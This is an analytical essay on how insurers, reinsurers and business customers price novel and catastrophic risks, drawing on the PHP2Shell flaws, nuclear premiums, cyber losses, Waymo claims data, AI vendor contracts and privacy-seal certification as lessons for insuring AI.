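PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a key role in finding the problem.

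The flaws were in ordinary software, but they resembled the accumulation problem that insurers fear from AI models. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, called PHP "a scenario of systemic risk that has long worried cyber insurers" (Jones, 2026, *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*). CyberCube pointed out that many manufacturers build PHP into products that customers cannot fix, and that customers may not know it is there (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*).

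Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, and attempts soon reached the millions. On October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). But Japanese banks had gone offline, and an outage like that can cost money even if no attacker gets in.

By late October some attacks had succeeded, though nobody had reported mass exploitation. A group with suspected links to China used AI to help exploit the flaws and took control of 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counted 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

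Not many insurance claims had arrived by early November, Hinton (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurer Coalition, gave several reasons. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of it is much harder because servers shuffle where data sits in memory. Websites also run many versions of PHP with different settings, so an attack designed for one often fails on another. Even after a successful break-in, the victim usually doesn't file a claim until weeks later, when a ransom note arrives or the theft is discovered.

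Henriques expected claims to follow, and AM Best and CyberCube expected losses to emerge over a long period. CyberCube did not expect a single catastrophe. On November 23 Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a flaw that gave attackers another way in. On December 3 Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the response was an overreaction. Because claims lag behind break-ins, the quiet first weeks are only weak evidence that total losses will be small.

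### What reinsurers could learn from PHP

The number of policyholders who share a weakness is a poor guide to how many will suffer a loss. If 70% of the 10,000 policyholders in the example use PHP and each of them loses $1 million, the total is $7 billion. If instead a working attack succeeds against only 5% of their setups, and attackers reach a tenth of those before the owners fix them, there are 35 losses, totaling $35 million. The 5% and the tenth are invented, but a reinsurer could estimate the real figures by comparing its insurers' lists of vulnerable customers with later claims.

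Those figures could change quickly, because variety protects policyholders only while adapting an attack to each setup takes a lot of work. Hinton reports that, according to the training company OffSec, researchers at the security firm Wiz used AI to finish in a week exploit work that once took a top team months. If AI let attackers adapt their methods to half of all setups instead of 5%, the example would produce 350 losses totaling $350 million. A reinsurer that based its prices on the mild losses of October 2026 would then be charging a tenth of what it needed.

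An AI model from a large provider has less of this protection, since thousands of businesses can use the same version. But the provider can fix it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. PHP users have to install fixes themselves or wait for a supplier to do it, and the median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws. A failure in a shared AI model might therefore hit more businesses on the first day than PHP2Shell did, but end much sooner. A model that businesses download and run themselves would be closer to PHP, because its developer can't update their copies.

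Reinsurance contracts, like liability policies, need a clear definition of a single event. Suppose a reinsurer covers an insurer's losses above $50 million from any single event, and PHP2Shell produces 100 claims of $1 million each over nine months. The reinsurer pays $50 million if the contract treats the claims as one event, but nothing if it treats each break-in as a separate event. Claims from a faulty AI model could be similarly spread out, since customers may discover bad advice months after acting on it.

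AI exclusions add another uncertainty. Attackers used AI to exploit PHP2Shell, so an insurer with the kind of broad exclusion that Phillips (2026) criticizes in *Viewpoint* might dispute a break-in that another insurer would cover. A reinsurer that counts only the policyholders using PHP would miss this difference in coverage.

PHP was also easier to trace than an AI model would be. Coalition scans its policyholders' internet-facing systems and could test which servers were vulnerable, and CyberCube had a database linking more than 600 technologies to PHP. An outside scan usually can't show which model a bank's internal agent uses. Reinsurers would have to get that information from insurers, who could ask for the model's name and version on the application form and require customers to report changes.

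## How well insurers have judged new and catastrophic risks

Insurers have paid too few AI claims for anyone to tell whether their AI prices are right. They have a longer record with other risks that were once new or that rarely cause a loss. Their old premiums are useful evidence because we can work out the probability a premium implied and compare it with what happened.

### Nuclear accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called the Rasmussen Report, estimated how often an American reactor's core would melt. Its engineers listed events that could start an accident, traced the equipment failures that might follow, and added up the chances of the sequences that ended in a melted core. Their estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. The method leaves out sequences that nobody thought of, so any omission makes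 the estimate too low.

Insurers were covering the same reactors. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked backward from the premiums to the accident rate they implied:

P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

P is the yearly chance of an accident that uses up the policy limit, S. R is the premium, N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, and F is the share of expected claims that comes from accidents that use up the limit. A corrects for investment income, refunds and similar complications.

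The main commercial pool charged $1 million to $1.75 million per reactor for up to $300 million of property coverage. Chernick and colleagues put F at 75% and N at 30%. If A is 1, the lower premium implies a chance of $1 million × 0.75 × 0.7 ÷ $300 million, or 1 in 571, and the higher premium implies 1 in 327. After adjusting A and making a similar calculation for liability insurance, they concluded that the commercial premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 400, within a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

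By February 1981, American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one accident bad enough to count, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The observed rate was therefore 1 in 517 reactor-years, or 1 in 416 without the small early reactors. The insurers' estimate was very close to this, while the Rasmussen estimate was nearly 40 times too low.

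Trout presents this as evidence that insurers were accurate in advance, but Chernick and colleagues used premiums for 1981, two years after the accident. An insurer that just counted accidents and reactor-years would have reached much the same number by then, so a fair test needs premiums from before 1979.

Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, collected premium figures in 1973 for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. For the top layers of liability cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1 million, of which 58%, or $580, was left after expenses. Dividing $580 by $1 million gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,700 of a loss that uses up the cover. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, by the economist William Wood, applied the same method to the layer that matched the accident's $25 million in settlements and got about 1 in 1,060.

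| Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engineering study, 1975 | Damage on the scale of Three Mile Island | 1 in 33,000 |
| Premiums in 1973 | Liability claims above $40 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Premiums in 1973 | Liability claims above $20 million | 1 in 1,060 |
| Premiums in 1981 | Accident that uses up the policy limit | About 1 in 400 |
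| Experience up to early 1981 | One accident, at Three Mile Island | 1 in 517 |

Before the accident, insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about two, and the engineers by a factor of more than 60. The events in the table are not identical, which explains part of the gap. Three Mile Island also led to a $25 million settlement, a kind of outcome the engineers may not have been trying to predict.

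A single accident is also weak evidence. With one accident in 517 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was 2.6% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 20,000 and 26% at the insurers' rate of 1 in 1,700, so the accident favored the insurers' figure by about ten to one.

Near misses provide more data. *Board Notification* (Robert Purple, 1982) summarized a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that screened 19,400 reports of reactor problems from 1969 to 1979. The analysts picked out 169 events that could have led to core damage and estimated how likely each was to have done so. Their overall rate was 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This range fits the insurers' 1981 figure well, though Three Mile Island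 was one of the three events that contributed most to the estimate.

The nuclear industry's own safety institute concluded that the study's rate was 30 times too high, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983). That correction would lower the rate to between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 7,000. But the institute counted the additional reactor-years up to 1982 but not the near misses from those years, and it gave credit for repairs made after the accidents. Its figure therefore reflects how safe the industry expected reactors to become more than how safe they were when insurers covered them in the 1970s.

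Trout also cites a 1992 NRC review, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), as proof that the insurers' numbers were better. Taylor reported that the risk of core damage had fallen substantially since the 1970s, and credited changes such as more reliable backup cooling and better operator training. But he didn't compare his results with insurers' estimates, so the conclusion about insurers is Trout's own. Taylor also warned that the absolute level of risk was very uncertain, partly because the analysis left out earthquakes, floods and high winds.

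Insurers look less accurate over the long run. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts over 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima make five core melts, or about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years. That is a tenth of the rate implied by the 1981 premiums and five times the engineers' central estimate, at the upper edge of their stated range. However, insurers reset their premiums every year, so a 1981 premium was not a forecast for 2011. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* notes that the observed accident rate depends heavily on the period chosen, and that American estimates had fallen to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000 by the early 2000s. The insurers were probably closer to the truth than the engineers about the reactors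 of the 1970s, but the evidence doesn't support a broader claim.

### How much of the premium was profit and caution

A premium can include a large profit or a surcharge for uncertainty, so these calculations may make insurers look more pessimistic than they were. Wood acknowledged that the calculation assumes premiums include neither, and he doubted both assumptions. Insurers sold nuclear cover through joint pools, which gave them a chance to keep prices high.

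The figure of 1 in 1,700 is especially weak. The pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, which is the price Denenberg used. An insurer that believed the Rasmussen Report would have needed only about $86 to cover expected claims and expenses, but it would still have charged $1,000. Denenberg may therefore have measured the industry's minimum fee rather than its estimate of the risk.

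Wood's figure of 1 in 1,060 comes from a price of $1,625, which was above the minimum. If $1,000 of that was the fee for tying up money, the other $625 implies a chance of about 1 in 2,800, which is still 12 times the rate in the Rasmussen Report for an accident of that size.

Refunds also lowered the real price. *Price-Anderson Act*, an insurance industry account of the law that limits reactor owners' liability, reports that the pools had returned 73% of premiums. Reducing Denenberg's estimate by 73% would bring it to about 1 in 6,400. The reduction should be smaller, because customers of the liability pool waited ten years for their refunds and lost the interest.

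Chernick and colleagues found little reason to expect a large surcharge for risk. In 1980 a total loss from one accident would have cost the pools $460 million, half of it reinsured abroad. The rest was about 4% of a year's profits for the large American insurers they checked. Those insurers' 1979 annual reports barely mentioned Three Mile Island and often gave more space to hurricanes. But the pools' 30% allowance for expenses already included 7.5% for catastrophes, and Chernick and colleagues admitted that they couldn't measure any further surcharge.

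Profit, caution and refunds could plausibly account for a factor of several, but the whole gap for an accident like Three Mile Island is a factor of about 30. The insurers therefore still did better than the engineers, though by less than the full gap. They may not have known more about reactors. They may have added a margin for their own ignorance, which improves on the experts' estimates only when the experts are overconfident.

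Trout describes how inspectors for the nuclear insurers' pool rate each reactor site and add a surcharge to the premiums of the worse ones. The ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so the inspectors seem to be detecting real differences.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from events such as data breaches, ransomware and the shutdowns that follow an attack. According to Trout, insurers usually aim for a loss ratio between 40% and 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

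In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya cost them about $3 billion. Yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that, overall, insurers had priced such incidents into their policies.

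By his own standard, though, 32.4% looks more like overcharging than accuracy. NotPetya also tested cyber insurers less than its total cost suggests, because some of the largest claims fell on other policies. The drug company Merck, for example, sought payment for a $1.4 billion loss under its property insurance. Those claims fell under silent cover and did not enter the cyber loss ratio, and the insurers facing them had not charged for the risk.

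Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, saying that criminals exploited people's fear and the sudden move to working from home. He points out that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. He may be right about the cause, but a cyber insurer promises to pay for attacks whatever prompts them, and ransomware was not new in 2020. Insurers had underpriced a risk they had chosen to cover. They also noticed within about two years and corrected their prices, which is a strength of yearly policies when losses arrive quickly.

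The cyber insurance record does not include a true catastrophe. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by the cyber insurer Coalition that American insurers face a 1-in-250 chance each year of a cyber catastrophe that costs them more than $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. He adds that exclusions and low limits for catastrophic events have helped keep cyber insurance profitable, so a good loss ratio may partly reflect what insurers declined to cover. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a more recent test, but few claims had arrived by early November.

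Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers struggled to tell firms with good security from those with bad security, and that AI insurers will struggle in the same way.

Both readings can be true. Suppose 1,000 firms of the same size each pay $30,000 for $1 million of cover. Half have a 1% chance of a full loss and half have a 2% chance. The insurer collects $30 million and pays out $15 million on average, so its loss ratio is 50%, in the middle of the target range. But it can't tell which firms are riskier, so a firm that cuts its risk from 2% to 1% still pays $30,000.

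Trout accepts that setting premiums for individual AI companies will be hard, but says insurers have other tools. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a firm that lacks multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could similarly insist on defenses against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. He also argues that even crude premiums that rise with a company's size and the riskiness of its sector discourage it from expanding too fast, though they may not reward it for taking care.

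That reply is a stronger argument for insurance than for trusting premiums as information. A premium based on revenue and sector would be the same whether a developer's safety claims were true or false. A checklist helps only if the insurer knows which precautions matter, which is often disputed for frontier models.

Cyber insurers' good estimates of total losses also depend on having many customers, so that errors about individual firms cancel out. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so misjudging one could make an insurer's estimate of total losses badly wrong. The insurer would have to examine each developer closely, as the nuclear pool does with reactors.

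### Terrorism and lockdowns

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of it, more than they had paid for any earlier event. Afterward, insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

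The danger to O'Hare surely did not rise 275-fold in a day, so the insurers must have charged far too little before the attacks, far too much after them, or both. Part of the price increase came from a shortage of capital, because insurers had just paid out so much of theirs.

Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. They had long used data from past epidemics to plan for years with unusually many deaths, and European solvency rules make them hold capital for such years. But insurers selling business interruption cover, which replaces income when a firm has to close, suffered heavy losses. They had not foreseen that governments would shut whole economies for months, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

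### Does hindsight decide what insurers recognized?

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk competently when they recognize it, even if they are unsure of its size, and fail badly when they never considered it. He counts reactor accidents, large cyberattacks and pandemic deaths among the recognized risks. The risks they had not considered, he says, were terrorism on the scale of September 11 and the pandemic's side effects on cyber and business interruption insurance. He adds that governments and markets missed these too, so the failures may not reflect a weakness particular to insurers.

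However, almost any failure can be put in the unrecognized group afterward. Insurers knew about terrorism. A truck bomb had exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, and reinsurers had stopped covering terrorism in Britain after a 1992 bombing in London. Trout calls it curious that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars drew so little reaction from American insurers. Insurers failed to imagine how large an attack could be, but misjudging the scale of a known danger still means pricing a recognized risk badly.

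The cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 are also hard to classify. If they count as cyber losses, insurers mispriced a recognized risk. Trout counts them as pandemic losses, which leaves almost no mispricing in the cyber record. Business interruption fits neither group well, because an insurer that believed it had excluded pandemics must have thought about them, but wrongly trusted its policy wording.

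A fairer test would use only what was visible before the loss, such as whether the insurer charged separately for the risk or had a model of it. Nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and pandemic deaths pass this test. Terrorism in 2001 fails because insurers covered it at no extra charge, and business closures caused by a pandemic also fail. Trout's cases still support him under this test, but they support a narrower conclusion, that insurers do much worse with risks they cover without charging for them.

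Insurers can charge for a risk and still misjudge it. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, although they all knew that hurricanes hit Florida. The successes Trout describes also come partly from policy limits, which kept the nuclear and cyber insurers from paying for the worst outcomes. Four case studies are too few to show how often insurers misjudge a recognized risk.

Insurers often talk about AI risk, so they recognize it in Trout's sense. But most of their exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, for which they don't charge separately. They covered terrorism in the same way before 2001. Some insurers are now adding exclusions, which reduce this exposure if courts read the new wording as the insurers intend.

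### Waymo's claims per mile

The most direct evidence on how insurers judge an AI system comes from driverless cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, to compare the cars' liability claims with those of human drivers. The study used these claims as a stand-in for crashes that were the car's fault.

Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims in 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2024) covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. It reported 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Swiss Re based the human figures on more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of driving.

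Waymo had only nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. With so few injury claims, the true reduction in them could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, though even 72% would be a large improvement. The smaller 2023 study was much less conclusive. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four injury claims in 3.8 million miles, and a driver no safer than average would have had none about 2% of the time.

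Many human drivers have old cars without modern safety features, so *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest Generation Human Driven Vehicles*, the paper behind the 2024 results, also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Waymo was a partner in the study and announced the results, so the study was not a fully independent check. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid, which removes one reason for Swiss Re to please Waymo, though Swiss Re may still have hoped for business from a growing company. Swiss Re would have had more at stake if it had offered to insure Waymo's cars for a tenth of the usual price per mile, because it would then have lost money if the results were wrong.

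Waymo now has over ten times as much data. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The analysis counted crashes instead of liability claims, so the fall from 92% to 82% doesn't show that the cars got worse.

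Even 270 million miles is too little driving to compare death rates reliably. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four over that distance.

The same article described a problem that would not have shown up in claims data. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so there was probably little to claim. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that the company had also issued two safety recalls by November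 30, one of them without a fix.

The crash record still stands, but these events show how far it can be trusted. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a flaw in it can affect the whole fleet at once. A low rate of past claims is good evidence about future claims on the same roads with the same software, but weaker evidence about claims on freeways or after the next update.

### Why the method does not transfer to frontier models

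Driving suits this method because a mile is a natural unit of exposure, and a mile driven by Waymo is reasonably similar to a mile driven by a person in the same city. There are also decades of claims involving human drivers to compare with. Crashes are frequent enough to count, most cost a limited amount, and there is usually an identifiable victim who knows something went wrong and whom to ask for money.

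Frontier models have no unit of exposure comparable to the mile driven. An insurer could count conversations, but a request for a recipe would count the same as a request for help with a cyberattack. Insurers also have no human record to compare with, since no person answers a billion questions a day on every subject. Victims may never discover that a model's advice was wrong or that a cyberattacker used a model. According to CSIS, a 2025 Geneva Association report judged generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three and had trouble meeting five more.

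The method could still work for some products built on frontier models. An insurer could compare an AI agent that processes refunds with the human staff who did the same job, counting complaints and wrong payments per 10,000 cases. Within months it would learn whether the agent was cheaper to insure, much as it can with a car. But it would learn almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. There is no comparable human claims rate for that danger, and an insurer that waited for enough claims to calculate a rate would act too late.

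## Business customers: testing, contracts and certificates

A bank that runs its refund agent on a developer's model has money at stake in how well the model works. If the bank overestimates the model, its staff have to redo failed work, and its customers demand compensation for bad advice, as Air Canada's customer did. Refunds also stop whenever the model is down. At 99.9% availability, the model is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If each hour of downtime costs the bank $20,000, it loses about $175,000 a year, and at 99% availability it loses ten times as much.

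Leaving a bad supplier costs money too, because the bank has already written detailed instructions for the model, connected it to the payment system and trained its staff. If moving to a better model would cost $300,000 and save $100,000 a year, the move is worthwhile only if the bank expects to use the new model for more than three years, which is a long time in this industry. A developer can therefore let quality slip somewhat after the sale, and the bank has the most leverage before it signs.

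The bank rarely pays for harm to strangers, however. Suppose two models handle refunds equally well, but the second costs $60,000 a year more and has better safeguards against criminals seeking help to attack hospitals. If the bank buys the second model, the criminals can still use the first, so the hospitals are hardly any safer. Even a bank that worries about being attacked itself gains almost nothing by paying extra, since its purchase doesn't change which models its attackers can use. This is why Weil doubts that buyers will demand strict safety tests for AI as they did for toasters.

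### Trials on the customer's own data

A business customer's best tool is a trial. For example, a bank choosing between two models can give both of them 2,000 old refund requests that its staff have already settled correctly, then count each model's wrong decisions. This tests the models on the job the bank wants done, which a published benchmark may not do. If the bank has kept the requests private, developers can't have tuned their models to them.

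If the first model gets 60 of 2,000 requests wrong (3%) and the second gets 100 wrong (5%), the gap is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in fewer than one in 500 trials. With only 500 requests, the same error rates would mean 15 errors against 25, a gap that two equally good models would have about one time in ten.

If the bank handles 100,000 requests a year and each error costs it $40, the better model saves it $80,000 a year. The bank should therefore be willing to pay up to that much more for it, so a developer can charge for making its model more reliable. This gives developers a more direct financial reason to be accurate about reliability than about most other safety claims.

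A more cautious bank can then run the agent alongside its staff for a month. The agent recommends a decision, a person makes the real one, and the bank compares them. The trial reveals problems that don't appear in old records, such as questions about a new product, but it probably won't reveal how the agent behaves under attack unless the bank also hires people to attack it.

Trials are much less useful for rare failures. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in a million requests, the bank has only about a 10% chance of seeing one in a year. Ten thousand banks of the same size would together see about 1,000 a year, but each would see at most a few and might dismiss them as flukes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, which could reveal the pattern. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them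 to improve practices, helping to reduce deaths sharply. However, businesses would have to be willing to report embarrassing mistakes, and calculating a failure rate would require a reliable count of total use.

A trial also goes out of date when the model changes. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A bank that had kept its 2,000 test cases could rerun them in that time instead of relying on its impressions.

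### What developers promise in their contracts

A contract can make the developer pay if the trial turns out to be misleading. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other. The large developers offer indemnities mainly for intellectual property claims, such as a photographer's claim that an AI-generated picture copies her work. They cap what they will pay for most other losses.

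| Vendor | Claims it will cover | Some exceptions | Cap on most other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Infringement by the service or its output | Test versions, trademark claims, output that the customer has altered | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic | Infringement by paid use of the service or its output | Trademark claims, patented inventions in the output, output that the customer has altered | Fees from the previous 12 months |
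| Google Cloud | Infringement by training data or output | Free use, trademark claims, continued use after a rights holder complains | Fees from the previous 12 months |

The OpenAI exceptions come from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13. Customers also lose this protection if they ignored or switched off relevant safety features, so they have a reason to leave the filters on. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain similar promises. Google Cloud calls its protection "two-pronged" because it covers both the data used to train a model and the material the model generates. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduce the exceptions. SaaSGuard (2026), a website that grades contract terms, quotes the cap for Google, with a separate limit of $5,000 for free services. In September 2023, Microsoft announced a comparable promise to defend commercial customers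 of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims if those customers had used its built-in filters.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its twelve-month cap to its intellectual property promises, so a customer that paid $10,000 in fees could in principle receive millions. Developers were evidently willing to risk their own money when fear of copyright suits might have put buyers off, but they haven't done the same for accuracy. Anthropic sells its service "as is" and requires customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose and to warn their own users to check factual statements. OpenAI's 2025 agreement guaranteed that the service would match its documentation in all material respects, but not that its answers would be accurate.

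Suppose the bank pays Anthropic $200,000 a year, and its agent mistakenly promises customers $5 million in refunds. Even if the bank could prove that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could normally recover no more than $200,000, or 4% of its loss. If the mistake happened three months after the bank started paying, the cap would be about $50,000. The bank couldn't recover lost profits.

The cap also reduces how much the developer gains from preventing the mistake. If 1,000 banks each paid $200,000 and each lost $5 million to the same defect, they would lose $5 billion together, but the developer would owe at most $200 million. If contract damages were its only concern, it would lose money by spending $500 million to prevent the defect. The developer could also lose customers, but the high cost of switching makes them less likely to leave.

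Some clauses make the customer cover OpenAI's losses. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer had to cover claims against OpenAI that arose from the customer's application. If someone harmed by the bank's agent sued both the bank and OpenAI, the bank might have had to pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the twelve-month cap would not have protected it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contracts and summarizes them automatically, the January 2026 version kept the cap on what customers can recover. OpenAI's November terms for agents also make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf.

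These terms are a starting point, and a large customer can negotiate better ones. A customer can also buy a performance warranty from another company, which may cover ordinary errors that the developer won't. But a business that accepts the standard terms learns very little from them about how reliable the developer expects its model to be, because the same cap applies whether the business uses the model to write birthday cards or to approve loans.

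### Questionnaires and certificates

Many companies send vendors a security questionnaire before buying from them, sometimes with hundreds of questions about passwords, backups, staff training and, increasingly, AI. The answers are the vendor's own statements, though a false one may give the buyer grounds to sue. Vendors also offer certificates and audit reports to avoid answering the same questions for every buyer. Anthropic, for example, keeps them in an online center for customers' security, legal and purchasing teams.

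One common type is the SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. A questionnaire doesn't provide this outside check. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers request the latest audit reports once a year and required them to keep the reports confidential. But the SOC 2 report covers controls such as who can open customer files, so a developer could pass every part of it while selling a model that tells people about refunds that don't exist.

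A certificate is evidence that a vendor is sound only if sound vendors are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. Suppose 80% of vendors are sound, and 95% of those hold a certificate. If 70% of unsound vendors also hold it, the certificate should raise a buyer's confidence that a vendor is sound only from 80% to 84%. If just 20% of unsound vendors hold it, the buyer's confidence should rise to 95%. If unsound vendors are more likely to hold it than sound ones, the certificate should lower the buyer's confidence.

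*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines a similar case, that of TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, which TRUSTe granted largely on the basis of their own descriptions of their practices.

To find out how the sites really behaved, Edelman used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites. It gave a different email address to each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware, and it looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman compared the ratings of about half a million of the web's most popular sites with the names of the seal holders.

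| | Sites rated untrustworthy | All sites in the group | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Edelman checked whether seal holders did worse only because they ran complicated sites, which can fail more tests. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. It also remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

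Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which insurers also face with high-risk customers. Untrustworthy sites gain more from looking trustworthy, so they have more reason to buy a seal that is easy to get. His historical data fit this explanation. By his measure, none of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. He had to assume that sites that behaved badly when SiteAdvisor tested them had always done so, so the trend is less certain than the comparison between certified and uncertified sites.

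TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two seals in its first ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

TRUSTe (2006) had rejected the findings when an earlier version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that the company did some checking, but they are compatible with Edelman's results, because bad sites could still have applied and passed in unusually large numbers. A better defense is that Edelman measured something other than what TRUSTe certified. As he acknowledged, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But he was testing whether the seal helped ordinary visitors, who probably took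 it as a sign of good behavior in general. He also disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did and required them to belong to a local bureau. A smaller share of its members were bad sites than among other websites, but three bad sites out of 287 are too few to rule out chance. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the program to new applicants. TRUSTe had more than twice as many certified sites in January 2006. Both programs charged the websites they certified, so a site that mainly wanted to look trustworthy had little reason to choose the stricter one.

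Edelman's figures are old, and they concern shoppers, who pay less attention to certificates than a bank's purchasing department does. When nearly every serious buyer demands a certificate, good vendors also have to get it, so its holders are unlikely to be worse than average. But buyers may still learn little from it, because almost every vendor has it. Nobody seems to have run Edelman's comparison on AI certificates such as AIUC-1 yet. A group of large buyers could do this fairly easily by giving certified and uncertified agents the same hidden tasks and counting the failures.

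### What buyers do in practice

Surveys suggest that many buyers worry about reliability. According to figures Trout and colleagues collected, 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. More than 90% said they wanted insurance designed for frontier AI, though saying so didn't commit them to paying for it. But businesses more than quadrupled their spending on frontier AI in 2025, even though few companies in the Deloitte survey had mature governance of agents.

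The same company may delay an agent that can move money while buying thousands of subscriptions to a writing assistant. That would be a sensible use of its own trial results, but it would affect the developer's income only where errors cost the customer money.

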